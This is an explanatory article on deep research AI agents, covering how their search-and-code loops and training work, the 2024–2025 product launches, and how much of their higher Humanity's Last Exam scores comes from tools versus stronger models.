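# Deep research agents and what they show about capability gained from search and code execution

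## What deep research agents are and how they work

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, spends minutes or hours repeatedly searching the web, reading pages and running code, and then writes an answer or a report with citations. Google released the first product under that name in December 2024. OpenAI followed in February 2025, and by the end of June Perplexity, xAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had launched similar products.

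The new agents scored well above earlier models on several hard tests, and commentators have cited those scores as evidence that AI can advance quickly through better tools as well as through larger models. But in some products the developers changed a lot else when they added the tools, so the higher scores may not be due to the tools alone.

### The parts of an agent

A deep research agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a given text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model can use only what it learned in training and the text it is currently given, whose maximum length is called the context window. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company trained its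 research agent with the methods it had used for o1, its first reasoning model.

Those methods are a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make text like the high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out the right steps in advance, as long as the result can be checked. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that Grok 3 learned through this training to backtrack out of errors and simplify its steps, and that it could spend anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes on a problem.

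A model cannot open a web page itself, so it writes a request in an agreed format, such as a search command with the words to look up. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. The search engine, the page reader and the interpreter that runs code are called tools. The software that passes messages between them and the model is called the scaffold. The scaffold also describes the tools to the model at the start, trims the record of the run when it grows too long, and ends the run if it reaches a limit on time or tokens.

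Retrieval-augmented generation, an older method, also gives a model outside text. Software fetches passages from a prepared collection, and the model answers from them. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, a survey of the field, say the difference is that the older method follows a fixed sequence of steps, while a deep research agent plans, fetches, revises its plan and fetches again. They divide the agent's work into planning queries, acquiring information, managing memory and generating the answer.

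The idea behind deep research agents is older than the products. *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) names WebGPT as an early model that could navigate the web and combine what it found. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in 2021 to operate a text-only browser. In 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and tool requests. Today's agents still follow that pattern.

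### One question through the loop

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) uses this question to show why the agent needs a code tool: "What percentage of Gold medals in the 2012 Olympics went to Sweden?" To answer it, the agent must find Sweden's gold medal count and the total number of gold medals, then divide the first by the second.

The scaffold first gives the model its instructions, a description of the tools and the question. The model then writes a plan. If the question asks what percentage of gold medals Sweden won, the plan is to look up Sweden's gold medals and the total for all countries, then calculate the percentage. Neither lookup depends on the other, so an agent can run both at once, which Shi and colleagues call parallel planning. Many questions don't allow this. For example, to find the longest-serving chief executive among the four largest American banks, an agent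 must first find out which banks those are.

Next the model requests a search, for example for the medal table of the London Games. The search returns titles, web addresses and short extracts, and the model requests the full text of a promising page. Huang and colleagues distinguish two ways of supplying it. A programming interface returns structured data quickly and efficiently. A browser that the agent scrolls and clicks as a person would is slower but reaches content that the interface misses.

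If the page lists gold medals by country but gives no total, the model writes a few lines of Python to add up the column and divide, and the scaffold runs the code and returns the result. The model would be more likely to make mistakes if it added a long column token by token. In OpenAI's version, the interpreter runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection, so the browser has to fetch the figures before the code can use them.

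A second page may show a different total, as can happen when officials strip and reassign medals years after an event. The model then notes the conflict in its written reasoning and changes its plan to search for the current official table. Once the counts agree, the model writes a final answer instead of another request and links each count to the page it came from.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) contains a compact formal statement of this loop. At step t the model receives a state sₜ, which holds the question and the record so far, and writes a thought and an action. If the action is a tool request, the scaffold carries it out and builds the next state:

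sₜ₊₁ = context_manager(sₜ, thinkₜ, resultₜ)

If the action is "finish", the run ends. The decision to stop therefore belongs to the model, and it can stop too early.

The agent needs a context manager because web pages are long. Moonshot AI reports that an agent without one can overflow its context window within 10 rounds. Discarding documents the agent no longer needed extended a single run past 50 rounds. In an early comparison, a model trained with the context manager used 30% more rounds than one trained without it and performed better because it gathered more information.

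The loop can be short. In *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API*, a guide on Anthropic's developer site, Li (2026) gave the bank question to the company's Claude Sonnet 5. The model wrote that it would identify the banks first, then wrote and ran four pieces of code, with short stretches of reasoning between them. It named Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase and gave the starting dates of all four chief executives. The run took 56 seconds and about 3,800 tokens of output. The amount of work can vary even for the same model and question. When Li ran the question again, the agent made 11 tool calls and wrote about 10,500 tokens to reach the same answer.

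Commercial products vary the pattern. In Google's, the user revises or approves the plan before any searching starts (Citron, 2024, *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*). A task manager keeps a shared record of progress so that one failed call does not force the whole job to start over (Google, *Gemini Deep Research*). Anthropic's version conducts "multiple searches that build on each other" (Anthropic, 2025, *Claude takes research to new places*). Anthropic later published its design, in which a lead agent draws up a strategy and sends out several sub-agents to search in parallel, and a separate agent handles the citations (The Decoder, *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*).

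### The launches and the models underneath

Seven launches in a little over seven months established deep research agents as a category, and running times differed widely from the start. Perplexity's agent took two to four minutes, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has its own ‘Deep Research’ tool now too* (2025), while OpenAI advertised 5 to 30 minutes for its agent.

The last of the seven, ChatGPT agent, merged OpenAI's deep research with Operator, an earlier agent that clicked and typed on websites. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the merged agent could reach material behind a login, which deep research could not do, and write a detailed report, which Operator could not do. It had a visual browser, a text browser and a terminal for typing commands to a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the agent's model only as new and in the same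 family as o3.

| Launch | Product | Model the developer named at launch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | Google: Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Citron |
| 2 February 2025 | OpenAI: deep research in ChatGPT | Early o3, with further training for browsing and data analysis | OpenAI |
| 14 February 2025 | Perplexity: Deep Research | None | Engadget |
| 19 February 2025 | xAI: DeepSearch | Grok 3 | xAI |
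| 15 April 2025 | Anthropic: Research in Claude | None | Anthropic |
| 20 June 2025 | Moonshot AI: Kimi-Researcher | Internal model of the Kimi k-series, with further training | Moonshot AI |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent | New model in the o3 family | OpenAI |

Google and OpenAI kept the same product names when they changed the underlying models. Google soon replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro with an experimental reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and credited it with a dramatic improvement in quality. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists Gemini 2.0 Flash beside the December 2024 release date, which shows how easily the versions are confused. In April 2025 OpenAI added a lighter version of its agent that ran on the smaller o4-mini. ChatGPT switched users to it automatically when they used up their allowance of the full version, so two people who tested "ChatGPT deep research"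 that spring may have tested different models.

### How OpenAI trained its agent

OpenAI built its agent by training an early version of o3, a reasoning model it had not yet released, on new browsing tasks it had created for research use. According to OpenAI, the model learned to search, click, scroll and interpret files, and to use Python for calculations, data analysis and graphs. It also learned to reason across many websites to find a particular fact or write a long report.

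Some of the tasks had a known answer, like the question about Sweden's medals, where a grader can compare the agent's percentage with the correct one. Open-ended tasks came with a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the response. For a market report, the criteria might include covering the main competitors and giving a source for each price. OpenAI used another reasoning model as the grader for both kinds of task, so the training signal for open-ended tasks was that model's judgement of the agent's response.

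OpenAI calls the method end-to-end reinforcement learning. The score depends on the finished response, and the resulting update changes how the model handles every step that led to it, from wording the first search to deciding to stop. Nobody labels the individual steps as good or bad. OpenAI reports that the model learned through this training to plan and carry out multi-step searches, backtracking where necessary.

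Moonshot AI trained its agent in the same general way and published more of the arithmetic. A correct run earns a reward r, and the share that goes to step i of a run with T steps is

r × γ^(T − i)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Take γ = 0.9 and r = 1 for illustration. In a correct run of 5 steps, the first action earns 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. In a correct run of 20 steps it earns 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. Training thus favours the shorter of two successful routes.

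Moonshot AI also designed tasks that a model could not solve, or could solve only inefficiently, without a particular tool. It generated many of its question-and-answer pairs automatically and filtered out ambiguous, trivial and incorrect ones. The company attributes the agent's improvement on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, almost entirely to this training.

Users don't see the training, and the products look alike to them. In *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote that the Google, OpenAI and Perplexity products "all do effectively the same thing", which is to collect information from many websites and turn it into a report using prompting and models with long context windows. That is a fair description of what the user gets, but it leaves out how the agents were trained, and a reader could easily conclude that each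 company had connected a search engine to a model it already had.

Anthropic's system comes closest to that description. It used two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4 to lead the work and Claude Sonnet 4 to search. Shi and colleagues classify the design as prompt engineering, separate from systems that rely on reinforcement learning. Google's case is less clear, because the company says it trained Gemini models for its product to break a problem into sub-tasks and plan over many steps, but gives few details of the method.

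OpenAI's agent differs from o1 in its underlying model, its training on browsing tasks, its tools and the time it spends on each question, so a difference in their scores can't be attributed to the tools alone. The Python tool was not new, since GPT-4o in ChatGPT already ran code in the same sandbox. OpenAI credits the training for the agent's record results at launch. Its description of that training omits the size of the browsing datasets and the amount of computation, so outsiders have to estimate the contribution of each change from test results.

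### The products in late 2026

Deep research is still a mode inside chat assistants, but it now runs on newer models and can read more sources. OpenAI moved its version from o3 and o4-mini to GPT-5.2 in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*, so the scores from the 2025 launch no longer describe the current product. Users can now connect their own apps, restrict searches to sites they trust, and interrupt a run to redirect it. Google's agent, which now runs on Gemini 3, can search a user's email and documents as well as the web. OpenAI has marked its announcement of ChatGPT agent as outdated and points readers to later products.

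Moonshot AI still offers its agent under the original design. According to the company's *Kimi Deep Research Overview*, a job takes 10 to 25 minutes and starts with clarifying questions to the user. On average, the agent finds 206 web addresses, keeps the best 3.2% of the content, and writes a report of more than 10,000 Chinese characters with about 26 cited sources.

Developers can also put such an agent inside their own software. Google made its agent available to them in December 2025. Haas and Basu Mallick write in *Build with Gemini Deep Research* that it runs on Gemini 3 Pro and was further trained specifically to reduce false statements and improve reports.

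The 2025 agents used code for calculations and graphs. Since February 2026, Anthropic's search tools have also used it to filter what they find. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* presents this technique, in which the model writes a program that discards irrelevant parts of a page before they enter the context window. The agent in Li's guide does all its searching and page reading inside programs that the model writes, and code execution is the only tool the model calls directly. A single question can involve more than 50 page requests, but the model receives only what the program prints.

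A developer can buy these tools and assemble the whole loop from a general model and a short script. The scaffold's settings still affect the score, and Li names them as a common reason outside evaluators get lower results than Anthropic publishes for the same models. One setting gives the model its total budget, 3 million tokens in the guide, so that it can pace itself and does not give up early. Another uses a separate model call to summarize the record when it reaches 200,000 tokens, and the agent continues from the summary alone. Li's instructions require the summary to begin with the user's question, word for word. Otherwise the agent keeps its findings but loses the question, and on long tasks it often asks the user to repeat it, which scores zero.

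## Why gains from tools are taken as evidence about the pace of AI progress

Forecasters often judge how fast AI is advancing by the computation that developers spend on training, because models that get more of it tend to score higher on tests. A model that improves sharply once someone connects it to a search engine doesn't fit that pattern, since its training computation has barely changed. Such cases are the starting point for this argument:

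1. A language model has abilities that it cannot show when it must answer at once in a plain chat window.
2. Tools, and other additions that developers make after the main training run, release those abilities cheaply and soon.
3. A forecast that counts only training computation leaves these gains out.

If all three premises hold, capability can rise faster than one would expect from the growth in training computation. Few people would dispute that a forecast based only on training computation is incomplete. It is harder to determine how much of an agent's score comes from ability the model already had, and whether gains from tools will continue.

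### Unhobbling and related claims

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher. The essay attributes progress to more training computation, more efficient training methods and "unhobbling", which means removing obvious obstacles that keep a model from using what it has learned. One example is letting models write out their steps. Aschenbrenner argues that before this, they were like a person who had to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that came to mind, and who would do far better with scratch paper. His other examples include tools, scaffolds and longer context windows.

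Part of the essay's evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. On METR's agent tasks, the base version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time and the version OpenAI first released succeeded 20% of the time. With better later training, tools and scaffolding, the figure rose to nearly 40%. All three results used the same base model, so the main training run can't explain the rise. But the later training, tools and scaffolding changed together, so the figures don't show how much the tools contributed.

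Aschenbrenner also listed ways in which the models of 2024 were still hobbled, including that they could not go away, research different approaches and come back with a long report. Google launched a product that did roughly this before the end of the year, which helps explain why people read deep research agents as confirming the forecast. Aschenbrenner expected a further large gain from longer reasoning. GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would correspond to months of work. An earlier experiment with the board game Hex had found that about 16 times more computation during play could replace 10 times more in training. Aschenbrenner forecasts something like a remote co-worker by 2027, but allows that unhobbling may not go that far and may leave "merely expert chatbots".

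Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) had already tried to quantify such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed techniques that developers apply after the main training run and concluded that most improved test scores at least as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would. The extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original run. They argued that improvements this cheap matter for regulation, because many more people can afford to improve a model than to train one, and because a safety test at release gives only a lower bound on what the model may later do.

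OpenAI made a different claim when it launched deep research. It argued that synthesising existing knowledge is a prerequisite for creating new knowledge, and that the product was therefore a significant step towards AGI capable of original science. This claim concerns the direction of progress, not its speed. A system could also meet the prerequisite long before it can do original research, just as many students can write a good literature review but have not yet produced an original result. A well-cited report is therefore little evidence that a system can do original research, which has to be tested by having it attempt some.

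### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare a gain in arithmetic with a gain in factual recall, Davidson and colleagues converted both into training computation. Let P(C) be the score of a plain model that developers trained with computation C, and let P\*(C) be the score of the same model with a tool or other addition. Now find the larger amount of training computation, C′, at which a plain model would do equally well, so that P(C′) = P\*(C). The compute-equivalent gain is

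CEG = C′ / C

Suppose a model scores 40% without a browser and 55% with one, and each doubling of training computation adds 5 percentage points to the score of the model without the browser. That model would need three doublings to gain 15 points, so the browser's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 2³, or 8. Aschenbrenner put the growth of training computation at half an order of magnitude a year, or slightly more than threefold. At that rate an eightfold increase takes about 1.8 years, so the browser's 15-point gain can be described as about 1.8 years of progress from added training computation.

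The result depends heavily on the test. If each doubling added only 1 point, the same 15-point gain would give a CEG of 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The browser would help no more than before, and the number would be large only because extra training helped so little. Davidson and colleagues warn about this, and they themselves calculated a CEG of 1.2 million for a mathematics test. They attribute such implausible values to the simple curve they fitted.

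The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is meaningless for tasks that a plain model could not do at any size. For example, no amount of extra training would let a model give this morning's exchange rate. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against comparing a browsing agent with a larger plain model on such tasks, and suggest comparing two agent designs instead. This rules out a CEG for much of what deep research agents do, but not for exam questions that a plain model can at least try.

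The 2023 estimates most relevant to agents were these:

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a small model with a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT, a model with a text browser | Over 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
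| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | Up to 10 times more |
| LATS, a scaffold that explores many attempts | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times more |

These figures are dated, since they describe models of the GPT-3 and early GPT-4 period. They were also rough at the time. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate and more in the overall pattern, because they ran no experiments and took the scores from papers whose authors had good reason to choose favorable tests.

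The WebGPT figure measures the gain from training rather than from a browser, since the models on both sides of the comparison had one. It rests on the finding that eight times as many human demonstrations of browsing improved the answers more than a thirteenfold increase in model size. A second WebGPT estimate, of over 220, starts from a model with no browser, but it combines the effects of the browser, the training and a step that picks the best of several answers.

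The research group Epoch AI later applied the same measure to reasoning models in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), estimating a CEG of around 10 on some mathematics and science tests. Using two versions of Claude, it attributed about half of the effect to the training and half to longer reasoning when answering. Because these gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3 from each. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from.

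A single multiplier can also mislead because it changes with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces it with a function of computation. In that paper's experiments, the advantage of a modern language-model design over an older one grew from 6.3 times to 26 times as training computation rose thirtyfold. Epoch AI's review of how fast AI software is improving, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), cites this result. Its best guess is that developers need about 10 times less training computation each year to reach the same capability, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times. It also notes that no published estimate fully captures improvements made after the main training run. Researchers therefore have no reliable trend for these improvements, which include gains from tools.

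### Four explanations of a higher score

A paired test gives a model the same questions with and without a tool. Suppose the score is 20% without the tool and 32% with it. There are four possible explanations for the 12-point gain, and they lead to different expectations about future progress.

The tool may have supplied something the model lacked, such as a fact it never learned or the exact result of a long calculation. If so, the gain should appear on questions that need such facts or calculations, and it should disappear if the model without the tool gets the right page or number in its prompt. Further gains would depend on what is online and how well search engines find it, and would level off once the tool reached most of what the questions require.

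Another explanation, unhobbling, is that the tool lets a model use ability it already had. A model may understand a programming problem well enough to solve it by trial and error, but be unable to test its attempts without an interpreter. If this explanation is right, scores should rise even on questions that need no outside facts, and even in models without training in the tool. A given model gains this way only once, but a stronger model may have more unused ability. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often gained more from such additions, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all. If stronger models do gain more, tools would amplify the growth that comes from training.

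Extra training may have taught the model to search well. To test this, an evaluator needs to give the same browser to a second model with the same base but no browsing practice, which should gain much less. An ordinary paired test can't show the difference, because it uses the trained model both with and without the browser. It can also hide part of the training's benefit if browsing practice improves the model's reasoning when the browser is off. If training explains the gains, future gains will depend on how much developers spend on practice tasks and reinforcement learning. That spending was negligible in 2023. For the early reasoning models, Epoch AI thinks it was most likely below 20% of the original training computation. At 20%, a tenfold increase would take twice as much computation as the original run, so developers can't keep multiplying it cheaply.

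Finally, the agent may do better because it does more work. An agent that reads 50 pages and reasons about each one uses far more test-time computation, the computation a model spends on a task after training, than a model that replies directly. If this explains the gain, the gap should shrink when the plain model is given as many tokens to reason with. If that model reached 26% in the example, half of the 12-point gain would have needed no tool. In its launch announcement, OpenAI charted success against the maximum number of tool calls and concluded that the agent does better the more it browses and thinks. But each call adds new text as well as another round of reasoning, so the chart fits the missing-information explanation equally well. If computation is the main cause, further gains will depend on how much users will pay for an answer.

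Gains from tools support the original argument only when the tools release ability the model already had. A tool that supplies missing facts can make a product very useful without being evidence of hidden ability. If most of the gain comes from further training or test-time computation, capability may still outrun a forecast based on the main training run, but only because the forecaster didn't count that computation.

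### A single step, or a gain that later models absorb

Giving a model its first web browser produces a one-time gain. In the invented example, the browser brought forward nearly two years of growth but would not make the following year's growth any faster. A series of such gains can look like a trend as long as developers keep finding new ones. Davidson and colleagues accept that some additions are probably one-time gains, such as having a model answer many times and submitting the most common answer. They also suspect diminishing returns when developers combine several additions for the same task. Three additions with a CEG of 10 each would give 1,000 if the gains multiplied, but they expect the real figure to be much lower. Still, they predicted continued improvement, because models could learn more tools and get more practice with them, and because newer agents in their survey had repeatedly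 beaten older ones.

Another possibility is that new models learn to do unaided what a scaffold used to do for them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared simple and elaborate scaffolds on a software engineering test. The advantage of the best elaborate scaffold peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and later narrowed. The institute could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the test had become too easy, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the newest models. Its older data are evidence against the idea that new models replace scaffolds, since even the strongest new model in a simple scaffold had failed to match the previous generation's best agent.

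More recent evidence favours absorption. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR compared its standard scaffolds with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products, measuring the length of task that a model could complete with each. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat the standard scaffolds in 50.7% of the resamples and Codex did so in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

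Both studies compare one scaffold with another, and even the simpler scaffolds let the model use tools. The results suggest that a capable model needs less help with planning and organising its work, but not that it could do without a browser, because training can't include pages that haven't been published yet.

### Checkable answers and open-ended work

Most tests of agents use questions with short, checkable answers, and developers can train on such questions easily. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, rising scores on checkable questions overstate progress on the work OpenAI meant by creating knowledge.

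*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both. A second model in a different scaffold failed in the same ways.

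More computation might not have helped. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's essay on the experiment, the agents stopped with over half of their model budget unspent. They had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day, often after trying a promising idea on poor or artificial data.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach. The team also acknowledges that it is known for doubting forecasts of explosive progress. Its members disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on early decisions, a problem that better training or a better scaffold might fix.

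Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning models with their predecessors gives the objection some independent support. Gains were large in mathematics, where a grader can check the answer, and barely visible on a test of creative fiction, though reasoning models also did better on a test of open-ended, creative answers. About 90% of the tests showed some improvement, but test designers favour questions with clear answers, so that share probably overstates how widely the gains apply.

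Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects on society. The essay on the experiment applies similar reasoning to AI research. It uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering under which the parts of a job that stay slow limit the speed of the whole. If agents make half of the work in a research project 100 times faster and leave the other half unchanged, the project still takes 50.5% of its original time, so it finishes a little less than twice as fast.

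## Exams taken by the same model with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) came out in January 2025, with questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. According to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, the exam has 2,500 questions from more than 100 disciplines, ranging from classics to quantum chemistry, and some include images. Every question is multiple choice or has a short answer, so a grader can mark it right or wrong. When OpenAI launched deep research a month later, it reported that the agent had scored 26.6%, compared with 9.1% for its earlier reasoning model, o1.

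Those two scores don't isolate the effect of tools, because the agent's model, an early o3 with extra training in browsing, was also stronger than o1. OpenAI's table had no score for that model without tools. Newer models may have been better even without them, since o3-mini, a small model released days earlier, scored 13.0% in the same table on the questions without images. OpenAI found that the agent's largest gains over o1 were in chemistry, the humanities and social sciences, and mathematics. Searching the web seldom solves a new mathematics problem, so the gain in mathematics probably came from better reasoning or from Python.

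### How much of the first jump came from the model

OpenAI released o3 itself in April 2025, and AI News listed its HLE scores as 20.3% without tools and 24.9% with Python and browsing. These figures make it possible to split the 17.5-point rise from o1 to deep research into steps:

| System | HLE score | Points added | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 without tools | 9.1% | – | – |
| o3 without tools | 20.3% | 11.2 | 64% |
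| o3 with tools | 24.9% | 4.6 | 26% |
| Deep research | 26.6% | 1.7 | 10% |

On this estimate, nearly two thirds of the rise came from the stronger model and about a quarter from giving it tools. The remaining 1.7 points would cover the agent's other differences, including its extra training and longer runs. The tools' share also includes the effect of some training, because OpenAI (2025) had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 how and when to use tools.

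The released o3 is only a stand-in for the model inside the agent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the preview it had shown in December 2024. The released version had less test-time computation available, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Deep research also ran on an early o3, which may have been closer to the preview. If, without tools, that early model would have scored 2.5 points lower than the released one, the model's share of the rise would fall to about half. A higher score would mean the tools account for even less of the rise than the table suggests.

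The o1 score is also lower than it would be on a neutral set of questions, because the organisers of HLE had screened out questions that o1 and other leading models of the time could answer. They did not screen against later models, so some of the 11.2 points may reflect how they chose the questions. HLE also shrank from over 3,000 questions in February to 2,500 by the spring. That change seems to have mattered little for o3, which scored 20.2% without tools in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). OpenAI notes there that it had run its earlier tests on a former version of HLE.

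### Later pairs on the same exam

Developers now often publish HLE scores both with and without tools. For some models, the scores are easiest to find in secondary sources. Stark's *GPT-5* (2025) transcribes the numbers from OpenAI's launch chart. The hosting company FriendliAI reproduces Moonshot AI's figures for Kimi K2 Thinking, and the online summary *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains the three most recent pairs of scores.

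The table also shows what share of a model's errors the tools removed. If a model scores N% without tools and T% with them, that share is

(T − N) / (100 − N)

A model whose score rises from 20% to 40% makes a quarter fewer errors, because its error rate falls from 80% to 60%.

| Reported | Model | Without tools | With tools | Gap in points | Errors removed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
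| April 2025 | o3 | 20.3% | 24.9% | 4.6 | 6% | AI News |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% | Scientific American |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 10.4 | 14% | Stark |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 30.7% | 42.0% | 11.3 | 16% | Stark |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (text-only questions) | 23.9% | 44.9% | 21.0 | 28% | FriendliAI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 | 13% | Google |
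| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 53% | 13 | 22% | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% | *Humanity’s Last Exam* |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 56.5% | 63.9% | 7.4 | 17% | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 | 19% | Anthropic |

Scores from different developers are only roughly comparable. Some developers use all the questions and others leave out those with images, which can change a score by more than tools do. On its Kimi site, Moonshot AI quotes OpenAI's score of 35.2% for GPT-5 with tools on the full set and reports its own measurement of 41.7% on the text-only questions. This 6.5-point difference is larger than o3's gain from tools. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) labels its full-set and text-only results separately. Two evaluators can also get different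 scores on the same questions. According to Moonshot AI, xAI's launch figure for Grok 4 on the text-only questions was 41.0%, while Moonshot AI's own test gave 38.6%.

Token limits also matter, because a model with tools is often allowed more reasoning. Moonshot AI allowed K2 Thinking 96,000 reasoning tokens without tools. With tools, the model could take up to 120 steps and use 48,000 reasoning tokens at each, for a maximum of 5.76 million, or 60 times as many. It probably used far fewer on most questions, but some of the 21-point gap between its scores may still come from longer reasoning. Anthropic's comparison for Opus 5 is fairer because the limit was 1 million tokens both with and without tools. The limit for Mythos Preview with tools was 3 million.

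Developers usually have a language model mark the answers, but they choose different models. Moonshot AI used o3-mini with the official HLE instructions, while Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6. Developers also block different lists of websites that may contain the answers. Some tables combine scores from different sources. In Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* (2026), the score for Gemini 3 Pro comes from a leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI, while Google computed the Deep Think score itself.

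Outside figures can differ from a developer's own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch page from later in 2026, lists Opus 5 at 63.6% with tools, about a point below Anthropic's figure. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5 at 53%, below even Anthropic's figure without tools. The model refused to answer 9% of the questions in that test. A lead of a point or two over a rival's model is therefore weak evidence that the model is better. The gap between one developer's scores for the same model with and without tools is more reliable, because the questions and the grader are normally the same for both.

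### The same tools with different models

Moonshot AI also tested several competing models under the conditions it had used for K2 Thinking, with search, web browsing and a code interpreter. The results on the text-only questions varied widely:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 23.9% | 44.9% | 21.0 |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 41.7% | 15.4 |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 7.9% | 21.7% | 13.8 |
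| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.8% | 32.0% | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the same score without tools, but with tools Sonnet 4.5 gained 12.2 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained almost nothing. If the tools helped only by supplying missing facts, two models with the same starting score should have gained similar amounts. DeepSeek-V3.2 may have had less practice with tools, or it may have worked badly with Moonshot AI's scaffold, and the scores don't show which. Moonshot AI also had an interest in the result, and it took the no-tools scores for GPT-5 and DeepSeek from other sources.

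Kimi K2 0905 is an earlier model that does not write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its score nearly tripled with tools. Some of that gain may come from the tool-use loop itself, which gives such a model many turns to work through a question it would otherwise answer almost at once.

### Whether the gap is shrinking

The gap between scores with and without tools has narrowed in points. Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gained between 10 and 13 points from tools in mid-2025, and the Claude models of mid-2026 gained about 8. This could mean that newer models can do without tools what earlier ones needed them for.

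A simpler explanation may be that tools remove about the same share of each model's errors. If that share were 18%, a model that scores 25% without tools would gain 13.5 points and one that scores 56% would gain 7.9, close to the actual gains for Grok 4 and Mythos Preview. Newer models gain fewer points because they have fewer errors left to remove, and the tools seem about as useful as they were a year earlier.

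The share of errors that tools removed did rise early on. In spring 2025, tools removed only 6% of o3's errors. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% without tools and 26.9% with them, so tools removed 7% of its errors. For every later model in the table, the share is at least 13%. Better training in tool use would explain the increase. xAI used reinforcement learning to train Grok 4 to write its own search queries and run code, in a training run that used more than ten times as much computation as its earlier ones. But xAI did not publish a version without this training in tool use, so nobody can tell how much it added.

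The gap between scores with and without tools is harder to track for the newest models. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra gives HLE scores only with tools (57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1), so a reader can't work out how much the tools contributed.

### Counting the gain in months

The time models without tools take to catch up is another measure of the gain. Deep research reached 26.6% on 2 February 2025. On 7 August, OpenAI reported 30.7% for GPT-5 Pro without tools, so the agent's lead lasted about six months.

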